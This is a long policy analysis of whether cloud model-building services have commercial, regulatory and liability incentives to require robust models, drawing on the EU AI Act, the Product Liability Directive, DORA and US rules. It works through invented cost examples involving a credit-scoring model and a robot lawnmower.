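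The newest large survey, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), covers security in general and questioned 2,112 businesses in late 2025. Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans. When buying software of any kind, 22% gave security a lot of weight. Another 38% did not treat it as a major concern because they bought from established companies. One medium-sized firm bought a new customer database even after pointing out that it lacked multi-factor authentication, a basic protection.

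Most of these surveys measured how firms protect themselves, which is only indirect evidence of what they ask their cloud provider for. The surveys also barely covered distribution shift, which affects even firms that attackers have no reason to target. Demand for help with shift could be stronger than demand for protection from attacks, but a customer who sees accuracy fall may retrain the model and never learn that a model built differently would have lost less accuracy.

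### When added computing is revenue

Adversarial training can multiply the computing bill, but cloud customers pay that bill. Amazon and Google charge for machine time, so the extra $6 to $25 for robust training of a small image model would be revenue for the provider. A provider with idle machines would earn its usual margin on the sale. If chips were scarce, it could have sold the same hours to another customer, so its gain would shrink towards zero.

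The main cost to a provider of requiring robustness is the business it might lose. A customer comparing two services on CIFAR-10 images would see about 93% accuracy from the standard one and 81% from the robust one, which would also take twice as long to build and cost more. A provider that only tested its models for robustness could also lose business, because showing 0% robust accuracy beside the 93% would make it look worse than a rival whose model was equally fragile but untested.

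These considerations fit into one inequality, which is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the literature. A provider adopts a robustness requirement when

mC + sH + T > L + E

- C is the added computing that customers pay for, and m is the provider's profit margin on it.
- H is the harm that the requirement prevents, and s is the share of that harm that the provider would otherwise have paid for.
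- T is the profit from customers' greater trust.
- L is the profit on lost sales.
- E is the cost of engineering and support.

Some invented figures show which terms matter most. Suppose a service has 100,000 customers, each of whom builds one model a year for $30 and runs it on an endpoint for $3,576. The provider's margin is 30%. Requiring robustness adds $10 of computing per build and $1 million a year in engineering costs, and causes 1% of customers to leave.

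The remaining 99,000 customers bring in about $0.3 million of profit on the added computing. The 1,000 who left would have brought in about $1.1 million, nearly all of it from their endpoints. Losing 280 customers would be enough to cancel the profit on the added computing. The provider falls about $1.8 million short, or $18 per remaining customer, and trust and avoided harm would have to make up the difference.

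If the requirement prevented an average of $500 of harm per customer, the total would be almost $50 million. The requirement would pay for itself if the provider bore only 3.6% of that harm, even without any gain in trust. Because the provider's share, s, is close to zero, preventing the harm gives it no financial reason to impose the requirement. The result also depends heavily on the type of model. On the Lending Club data, robust training hardly changed how many honest defaulters the best model caught, so few lenders would leave over accuracy. If none left, the shortfall would be $0.7 million, or $7 per customer.

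Outside pressure would work through different terms:

| Pressure | Main effect on the inequality |
|---|---|
| Law | Reduces L, because rivals have to meet the same requirement, and can raise s through fines |
| Liability | Raises s, because the provider pays for more of the harm |
| Purchasing | Raises T, because large buyers favour robust services |
| Certification | Raises T by making robustness visible, and can reduce E if providers share tests |

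The inequality leaves out timing. Lost sales and engineering costs come immediately, while trust may take years to build, so a manager who has to meet this year's targets could reject a requirement that would eventually be profitable.

### Reasons providers might act anyway

A large provider has a reputation to protect. The 38% of UK businesses that rely on established companies in effect trust the brand instead of checking security, and a well-publicised failure could reduce that trust. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, list reputation, regulation and usefulness as the main commercial incentives for safety research. They classified 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Robustness accounted for 13%, and better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, for 39%. These firms develop frontier models,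 so the comparison with AutoML is loose, but it suggests that cloud providers will find it easier to justify robustness work that also improves ordinary performance, such as tests on recent data.

Regulated customers can put more pressure on vendors. A bank security officer told Karaosman and colleagues that auditors would reject a system whose conclusions the bank could not explain. The head of a cyber defence team would not use AI for critical monitoring without safeguards against poisoning and manipulation. Of the 14 people surveyed, four or five had directly encountered such attacks (the paper gives both figures). However, consultants reported that clients often acquired AI features because they came bundled with other products, then left many of them switched off. Customers who refuse to use a feature put little pressure on a vendor that has already sold it to them.

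Financial supervisors have influenced cloud firms before. Ascierto (2019), in *Big Tech Regulations*, reports that the US Federal Reserve examined an Amazon data centre in Virginia, focusing on its backup systems and ability to withstand failures. Large companies are also demanding more from their suppliers. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 41% of large UK businesses required suppliers to hold some security certification, up from 21% a year earlier, although only 155 large businesses took part. Among businesses of all sizes, the figure was 11%. Narayanan argues that personnel, legal and IT departments already slow sales of AutoML tools by objecting to missing fairness and audit features. If those departments started asking about robustness, L would include the sales a provider loses by doing nothing.

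Large providers can also spread the expense over more customers. The $1 million of engineering in the example comes to $10 per customer for a provider with 100,000 customers, but $1,000 per customer for a small vendor with 1,000. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Those shares cover all cloud infrastructure, not just model building, but a change of default at these three firms could reach a large part of the market.

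The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. Customers who switch may have to pay fees to move their data, and their staff have to rewrite software and learn another firm's products. Ascierto noted in 2019 that the number of services offered by the three largest providers had almost tripled in three years to nearly 300, and that understanding them had become a specialised career. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, bans switching charges from January 2027, but customers will still have to do the work of moving.

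If customers rarely leave, a provider loses few of them by requiring robustness, so L is small, and few by neglecting it, so T is small too. A customer who dislikes the requirement can rent a machine from the same provider and run a free tool such as AutoGluon, which is easier than switching clouds. The provider would then keep most of the revenue, so the 1% loss in the example may be too pessimistic.

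On this reasoning, the largest providers could afford to require robustness, at least for tables, but would gain little from it. Their recent decisions fit this explanation better than the view that reputation is already reason enough to require it. Amazon has withdrawn its bias and drift tools from new customers, and all three default scores still leave out robustness.

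## Which laws could require robustness, and whether they reach cloud providers

A law could give a cloud provider more reason to require robustness by holding its rivals to the same standard. The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing this. It requires credit-scoring models and other high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it places that duty on the system provider, which for a loan model is usually the lender. The cloud provider has to help the lender comply, but could probably do so without making any of its models more robust. American rules also leave most of the work to the cloud provider's customer.

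### What Article 15 requires

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing, lists credit scoring and employment decisions among the high-risk uses. The Act's entry for credit scoring covers people, not companies, and excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act therefore doesn't require a model that scores loans to companies to be robust, even if the same cloud service built it in the same way as a model that scores people.

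The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the wording of the main duty:

- High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.
- They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.
- They must resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples.

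The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than most researchers do. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the legal term to unintended failures, such as those from distribution shift, and place adversarial examples under cybersecurity. For the lender, the rise in freelance applicants is a robustness problem and the dishonest broker is a cybersecurity problem. The broker may not fit the wording of Article 15, which refers to "unauthorised third parties", because the lender has authorised the broker to send in applications. A court might well decide that this permission does not cover false applications.

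Nolte and colleagues interpret "appropriate" robustness as "as resilient as possible", which makes the duty stricter for accidental failures than for attacks. They suggest this is because a firm has more control over its own system's faults than over what attackers do. Under both duties, the system provider can take into account the system's purpose and the state of the art, and some risk may remain if it is acceptable.

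The lender could therefore meet much of the cybersecurity duty without adversarial training, for example by confirming incomes from tax records. But Nolte and colleagues argue that a firm must assess each component separately before judging the whole system. On that reading, the lender still has to test the model. If it did badly, the lender could add more checks around it instead of demanding a more robust model from the cloud provider.

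### Who must do what for one loan model

Suppose the lender builds its model with an automatic cloud service and uses it to score its own applicants. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a system provider to include anyone who has a system built and uses it under their own name. The lender is therefore the system provider, even though it doesn't sell the model. It is also the "deployer", the Act's word for whoever uses a system under their own authority.

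If the lender instead bought a finished scoring product from a software company, that company would be the system's provider and the lender only its deployer. A cloud provider that sold such a product under its own name would have to meet Article 15 itself. Selling a general tool does not create that duty. According to Mondaq, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk under this list only if its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses. Sales material counts as evidence of that purpose, so if a cloud provider advertised a template for scoring consumers, the template would be more likely to count as high-risk.

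The work on the lender's own model might divide like this:

| Task | Lender | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | Sets the perturbation budget and lists likely shifts | Describes known weaknesses of the service |
| Training | Chooses the data, columns and metric | Runs the search and explains how it ranks candidates |
| Testing | Attacks the finished model and tries it on shifted data | Gives the access this needs and any results of its own |
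| Assessment | Checks the system against the Act and keeps the records | Supplies facts the lender cannot find out alone |
| Use | Monitors the model and reports serious incidents | Warns of new vulnerabilities and changes to the service |

The Act puts the lender's tasks on it directly. The cloud provider's tasks depend on what the two firms write into their agreement.

The Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess those systems themselves, so a lender that builds its own model would not need the outside certification that industry groups price at more than €200,000. Nobody outside the lender has to see the test results before the model goes live, although a supervisor can ask for them later. The Act also requires instructions for use that state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A software company would have to give these figures to its buyers, but a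 lender using its own model would be writing them for its own staff.

Breaking the Act's high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties that carry this fine include those of providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not those of suppliers under Article 25(4). Companies that only supply tools also fall outside the Act's definition of an "operator" and are not in its opening list of the firms it applies to. National law might fill this gap, but for now a lender with a poorly tested model seems to risk much more than a cloud provider that was slow to help.

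### What the cloud provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 25* page shows that article of the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 4 covers any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must sign a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The generally acknowledged state of the art sets the standard for this help.

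This wording almost certainly covers an automatic model-building service, because the 2026 amendment added "AI model", which is what the service returns. Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions suppliers that help with model training, retraining, testing and evaluation (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*).

The main exemption covers tools, services, processes and components that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, do not qualify. If the lender ran AutoGluon, Amazon's free tool, on its own computers, Amazon would not need an agreement with the lender for the software. The same would probably apply to the open-source code that Amazon now recommends in place of its closed bias and drift tools. A supplier that moves a check from a paid product to free, open-source code can therefore also remove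 its duty to help customers use that check.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, works out what suppliers might have to share for Article 15. The suggestions include:

- how well the input performs, and how much this varies over time and between settings;
- what can make performance deteriorate;
- how the supplier measured performance and what it tested;
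- known faults, vulnerabilities and safeguards;
- updates and fixes, as they appear.

Schnurr thinks the supplier must at least provide any relevant information the customer could not reasonably obtain alone. The lender can attack its own finished model without the cloud provider's help, but it cannot see which weaknesses that model shares with other customers' models. A warning about those shared weaknesses could be the most useful help a cloud provider can offer.

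Much of the remaining information would fit on one page. The provider could state that its service ranks candidate models by F1 on unaltered data and never tests them against attacks, and that the provider makes no claim about their robustness. This disclosure would help the many customers who assume that robustness comes with the service, but it wouldn't make the models more robust.

Paragraph 2 of the same article applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. It requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give access for testing, unless the provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 4, which fits the lender's case better, does not list these specific duties or include this exemption.

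Schnurr proposes official guidance that would limit suppliers' duties. Suppliers could exclude high-risk uses in their terms, and would owe help only to a system provider with whom they have a direct contract about that system. Without such limits, duties meant for high-risk systems could spread to firms that don't know where their products are used, such as the operator of a search engine that an AI agent queries while running. Some suppliers might then stop selling to hospitals or lenders.

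The worry is reasonable for the search engine but much less so for a service that trains the credit model. If all three large cloud providers banned high-risk uses in their standard terms, lenders would have to stop using them, or carry on in breach of contract and without the providers' help. Schnurr would not let a supplier rely on the ban if it had marketed its product for such uses or had knowingly accepted one. But a firm with 100,000 customers seldom knows what each of them is building. It could ask customers to tick a box when they start building for a high-risk use, and then send them the agreement automatically. Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com supported the project or gave input, though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

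The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps carry out the Act, can publish model contract terms, but their use is voluntary. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, the Brussels think tank that also published Schnurr's paper, reports that the office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. A lender could cite them in arguing with Amazon over what help is necessary, but at present it has little more than the wording of the paragraph to rely on.

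### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. It set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring and hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices.

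Late technical standards were part of the reason. The delay had made compliance a heavier burden than expected, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Commission had proposed starting the duties only when standards and guidance were available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE notes, so a lender will have to comply in December 2027 whether or not a standard exists.

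White & Case points out that the extra time does not materially reduce the work. Some firms may use it to launch early, because the Act exempts systems already in use on the starting date until their design changes significantly. A lender that put a fragile model into service in November 2027 could keep using it for years if retraining it did not count as a significant design change.

### The missing standards

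EU product laws have worked in a similar way since 1985. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains that the laws set "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission then checks each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the authorities presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

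The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by 30 April 2025. In late 2026, a lender still has no cited standard to follow on either robustness or cybersecurity:

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | New project since 4 August 2026, with no draft listed |

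The first row comes from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards portal. The forecast for cybersecurity comes from CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. It also shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The entry for robustness comes from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute. In November 2025, Portail Qualité listed accuracy and robustness together as the second part of a two-part standard. The committee has since given robustness its own part.

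The robustness standard is unlikely to be ready in time. Work on the cybersecurity standard began in November 2024. The draft went out for public comment after 18 months, and the standard should be published after 26. At the same pace, the robustness standard would go out for comment in February 2028 and be published in October 2028, ten months after lenders have to comply. The Commission's review would add to the delay. The committee may be quicker this time, since it can reuse material from the earlier plan.

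CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the final vote. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

Until then, the lender has to show by other means that it meets Article 15. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. ETSI, another European standards body, has published a baseline for AI security that both suppliers and users can follow. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the baseline's 13 principles, which run from design to retirement and cover data poisoning. But ETSI wrote it for systems that rely on deep neural networks, and the lender's best model may well be a set of decision trees. Following either document is useful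 evidence, but it does not bring the legal presumption that following a standard cited in the Official Journal would.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how the work is going because the committee's minutes and lists of participants go only to its members. A lender, for example, cannot yet find out whether the robustness standard will contain a test that its model could fail. The Commission has justified the restriction on grounds of data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman questioned this during an inquiry, and also asked whether the Commission had the expertise to review the standards and whether it would write its own specifications if they proved deficient. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission to be more open.

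### A duty without a test or threshold

Article 15 does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. Nolte and colleagues criticise it as vague on several points, including the lack of a definition of "consistent" performance, although every model's results vary somewhat with its random seed and data. They also note that the choice of accuracy measure affects how robust a model appears.

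The lender's table shows how serious that last problem is. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on altered ones, where a smaller difference is better. As before, a model that approves everyone is 90% accurate. A broker who alters an application can't change the model's decision, so its accuracy under attack is also 90%. The difference is zero, which makes the model perfectly robust by this measure even though it approves every bad loan.

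A law could avoid such results by prescribing the test, but the test would soon be out of date. A legislator in 2019 might have chosen a PGD attack with 20 steps. The FastAT Benchmark showed that a model can do well under that attack and much worse under AutoAttack, which appeared a year later. Different uses also need different thresholds. A test on X-rays might limit the change to each colour value to 8, while a test on loan applications might limit the change in income to 5%. Standards bodies can revise a test more quickly than a parliament can, and can write separate versions for separate uses.

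This is a good argument for leaving the details to standards, but only if the standards are specific. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the cybersecurity draft may be specific, since the draft's stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. If the robustness standard only required firms to choose suitable tests and record the results, the lender could comply with it using the model that approves everyone. A better standard would specify how firms test and report, requiring several measures and, as in Talluri's Auto-ART, the worst result, but let the acceptable score vary with the use.

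### American state laws and bank rules

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that would have made developers and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with SB26-189, which applies from January 2027 and mostly requires disclosure. Developers must give businesses that use their systems documentation covering matters such as intended uses and known limitations. Those businesses must tell people when an automated system plays a part in an important decision, such as one about a loan. They must also explain unfavourable outcomes and offer a human review. Fragility could count as a known limitation, but only if the developer has looked for it.

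Texas rewards testing more directly. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans intentional misuse, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. It protects a firm that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency. This protection is valuable because penalties for a violation that cannot be fixed run from $80,000 to $200,000.

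NIST's main framework advises firms to evaluate security and resilience and to record how far their results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system, but it sets no minimum score. The Texas law doesn't ban fragile systems either, so a lender whose model fails by accident hasn't violated it and gains little from the law's protection.

American bank regulators addressed robustness long before these laws. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, advised banks to show that a model is robust and stable and to test it over a range of inputs, including extreme ones. Banks using an outside vendor's model were to ask for evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested it, and to rely more on their own tests if the vendor would not reveal the details. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance aimed mainly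 at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under the bank rules, as under the European ones, the customer is responsible and has to obtain what it needs from its supplier. Guidance is not binding in the way a statute is, but examiners visit large banks regularly, and those banks buy enough cloud services to bargain with suppliers. Many online lenders are not banks, so the guidance does not cover them, and they are more likely than large banks to need a no-code service.

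### Laws that already apply to cloud providers

European law regulates cloud providers directly for other purposes. The NIS2 directive requires them to secure their own networks and report serious incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025 and also covers their most important technology suppliers. In November 2025, EU financial supervisors put AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft on a list of 19 critical suppliers. The supervisors can inspect these firms and recommend changes. If a firm withholds information, they can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover until it complies, for up to six months.

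A supervisor with such powers could ask how a cloud provider tests the models it builds for lenders. But DORA aims to keep services secure and running. A service that did both but returned inaccurate credit scores would probably not break its rules, so lawmakers would have to extend the Act, or supervisors interpret it broadly, to cover such errors.

Other proposals would have cloud firms supervise their customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers of computing power could keep records of large AI projects, verify customers' claims about them and help enforce the rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud firms identify foreign customers and report when they trained very large models. These plans concern the most powerful AI systems, and a loan model that trains for an hour would fall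 far below their thresholds.

Rules for cloud providers are harder to apply to a firm that only rents out machines, because it usually cannot see what its customers run on them, and many customers would object if it looked. This is less of a problem for a service that builds models automatically, since it already handles the training data, runs the search and scores each candidate. It could also attack the winning model to test its robustness, without any new access to the customer's data.

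### A direct duty, or help for customers who have one?

A law making cloud providers deliver models that reach a fixed level of robustness would be hard to justify. The provider doesn't know that a broker might overstate income by 5%, or that the lender can check incomes against tax records. A shop that sorts its own product photographs could lose accuracy in exchange for protection against attackers it doesn't have. The present arrangement avoids such waste because the lender chooses its own protections, and customers with no high-risk system aren't required to have any.

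A narrower duty would make providers test every model they build and report the results, which fits much better with what they control. A rough comparison can use the earlier service, with 100,000 customers each building one model a year, and assume that 2,000 of them build high-risk systems. At CEPS's estimate of €1,283 a year each, staff work on robustness would cost those 2,000 customers about €2.6 million. If the test software costs the provider $1 million a year and each test costs $1.20, testing all 100,000 models would cost about $1.1 million. With a euro worth a dollar, the duty would pay for itself if it saved high-risk customers 44% of their staff work on robustness.

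That is a lot to expect, since built-in tests would replace only some of the seven tasks in CEPS's estimate. But the calculation leaves out the benefit to the other 98,000 customers, some of whom would learn that their models are fragile. The provider could also offer the standard tests to everyone and run the more expensive ones only for customers who declare a high-risk use.

The same duty would be much harder on a small vendor. A vendor with 1,000 customers, 20 of them high-risk, could save those 20 at most €26,000 a year but would still have to spend about $1 million on software. Such a vendor might leave the market to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lawmakers could apply the duty only above a certain size, as DORA does with its list of critical suppliers, or pay for free test software that any vendor could add. The 2026 amendments reduce paperwork and penalties for smaller firms but were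 not designed for this problem.

Small customers have a different problem, because Article 25(4) relies on two firms negotiating an agreement. A lender that pays $3,600 a year will get Amazon's standard terms, with little negotiation. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed making unfair terms unenforceable when a supplier of AI tools or services imposed them on a small firm or start-up, but the final Act left that clause out. Under a direct duty to test and report, a small lender would get the same test results as a large bank without bargaining.

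Reporting robustness test results could also make it easier or harder for a lender to change cloud providers, depending on whether the providers use the same tests and format. If they didn't, a lender that moved would have to rebuild much of the evidence behind its assessment. A standard for both would let the lender build the same model on two services and compare their robustness before choosing.

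## How liability and insurance could put a price on fragile models

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens, so the firm gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives this incentive to makers of software, including software that runs in the cloud. The directive covers injuries and damaged belongings but not purely financial losses. A cloud provider could therefore have to pay when a model's failure causes a machine to injure someone, but would rarely have to pay when a model misjudges a loan application.

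### Spending up to the damages avoided

A firm that wants to keep its total costs down takes a precaution when

cost of the precaution < s × reduction in expected damages

Expected damages are the likely number of accidents in a year times the average damages per accident, and s is the share the firm pays. The American judge Learned Hand made much the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless.

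Suppose a company sells robot lawnmowers with an image model that stops the blade when the camera sees a hand or foot. The company built the model with an automatic cloud service, using pictures taken on sunny days, and the model sometimes misses people at dusk. The mowers injure four people a year, at €50,000 each in damages. The company could take three measures, one after another, with these invented costs:

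| Measure | Cost a year | Injuries a year afterwards | Damages avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model at dusk and slow the mower where it fails | €10,000 | 2 | €100,000 |
| Collect and label pictures taken at dusk | €30,000 | 1 | €50,000 |
| Add a second camera and model | €60,000 | 0.5 | €25,000 |

A company that pays all the damages takes only the first two measures, which cuts the total yearly cost of precautions and injuries from €200,000 to €90,000. If the company pays only a quarter of the damages, the second measure saves it just €12,500, so it takes only the first. The total rises to €110,000, and the mowers injure one more person every year. If the company pays only 5%, even the first measure costs it more than it saves. Cloud providers are close to this position today because their contracts leave other people to bear nearly all the damages.

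Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court finds it was careless. That works well when the court knows which precautions are reasonable, but robustness has no agreed test or threshold. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so it has to judge for itself which precautions are worth taking. The EU directive uses strict liability, although courts still have to decide what "defective" means.

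### Is the cloud service a product?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) classes software as a product. Under its preamble, this includes software that customers use through the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive does not cover services, except for "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

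The directive doesn't mention automatic model building, but its definitions suggest the following:

| What the cloud provider supplies | Probable status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model-building service | Software, and so a product | The mower does not contain it |
| A finished model installed in the mower | Component | The mower company may be its manufacturer |
| An endpoint that the mower calls while running | Related service, which counts as a component | The fault may lie in the customer's model |

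The mower company is clearly the manufacturer of the mower. The cloud provider is also liable if it made a defective component that the company built in. The provider would probably argue that the customer developed the model and only used the service as a tool, like a drill. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives this some support, suggesting that a firm that trains an AI on its own data could become liable as a manufacturer. But unlike a drill, the service makes design decisions, choosing the type of model and the winning candidate, so a court could rule either way.

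Even a provider that made the component has a defence if the fault came from the mower's design or the mower company's instructions. The defence would probably apply if the training set had no pictures taken at dusk. It would be much weaker if the data were good but the search had picked an unusually fragile network.

### What counts as a defect, and who has to prove it

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, which for a mower surely includes use at dusk, as well as its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the existence of a more robust training method does not by itself make an ordinary model defective. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a provider could not escape liability by stating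 that it never tests its models.

If someone deliberately exploits a defect, the manufacturer still owes the full damages. It can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but that would be hard to argue about a weakness that a standard attack finds with little effort. A manufacturer can usually also avoid liability if the defect arose after the sale, unless the cause was software under its control or a missing safety update. This exception matters for distribution shift because a provider that runs the endpoint may still control the software when conditions change.

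The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include the AI Act's robustness duty where it applies;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

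A court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under it claimants need not explain how an AI system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

Disclosure may be just as useful to claimants. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists testing materials and monitoring data among the evidence that German courts could demand under the draft law. Under the final law, courts can also order disclosure from software and service providers that are not being sued, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Someone injured by a mower could ask for the cloud provider's test results while suing only the mower company, though the provider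 could withhold trade secrets. Some firms may respond by testing less, since a bad result is evidence against them, but a firm with no results will find it hard to rebut a presumption.

Many claims could still fail because victims must prove causation. Suppose a measure would have cut the mower injuries from four to three. The chance that it would have prevented any one victim's injury is 25%, but many courts require more than 50%. All four victims could lose their cases, and the company would pay nothing for skipping a measure worth €50,000 a year. In the earlier lending example, robust training would have prevented 17 of 266 bad loans, so the chance for any one loan was about 6%.

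An expert can run the recorded picture through a more robust model to see whether it would have stopped the blade, a check that is impossible with a medicine. The check requires the mower to store its pictures and the company to keep old versions of the model, so a rule on record-keeping might help claimants as much as a rule on proof.

### Which losses count, and what contracts can change

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, with exceptions for professional use. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it.

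These limits exclude almost everything that can go wrong with the lender's model. The lender cannot recover its losses on bad loans, and a freelancer whom the model wrongly refuses cannot claim compensation. A buyer who falls ill from a counterfeit medicine that an image model failed to detect has suffered a covered harm, but would have to show that the model, and not just the medicine, caused it.

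A cloud provider cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and national law cannot cap the amount. But if the mower company pays the damages, national law decides how much it can recover from the cloud provider. The directive expressly lets customers of small software makers waive repayment by contract. It has no similar provision for large software makers, but it doesn't clearly invalidate contracts that limit what they must repay.

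Under Amazon's usual limit, the mower company could recover at most a year's fees, or about €3,600 if the mowers used an endpoint and perhaps €30 if they ran the model themselves. The higher figure is 1.8% of the €200,000 in yearly damages. Most victims will know only the name on the mower, but if they sued the cloud provider directly and won, the provider could have to pay the full €200,000 first and then try to recover some of it from the mower company.

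For the invented cloud service in the earlier inequality, a robustness requirement paid for itself once the provider bore 3.6% of the harm it prevented, or 1.4% if no customers left because of the requirement. If the directive covered a tenth of that harm and the provider paid for a fifth of that tenth, it would bear 2%. Liability would then be enough to justify the requirement only if few customers left.

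### How far EU states have got

An EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so claimants need a national law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law and that 12 other states had drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed 13 states with no significant progress, including France and Spain. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the 9 December deadline.

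The national laws also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty in proving a case might be enough for a presumption. Finland will also continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Claimants with a choice of country may well sue in these countries.

Across the EU, the new rules cover only products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A model from before that date stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. The UK may follow later. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on treating software and AI as products and expects to report in late 2027.

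### The withdrawn directive and American law

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. In claims based on fault, courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The freelancer now has to rely on national liability law and on rules about data protection and discrimination, and in practice would probably sue the lender.

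American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company that a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Google had allegedly helped to build its models into the app. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider that works closely with a customer, but it would be much harder to apply to one that only offers a self-service tool. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

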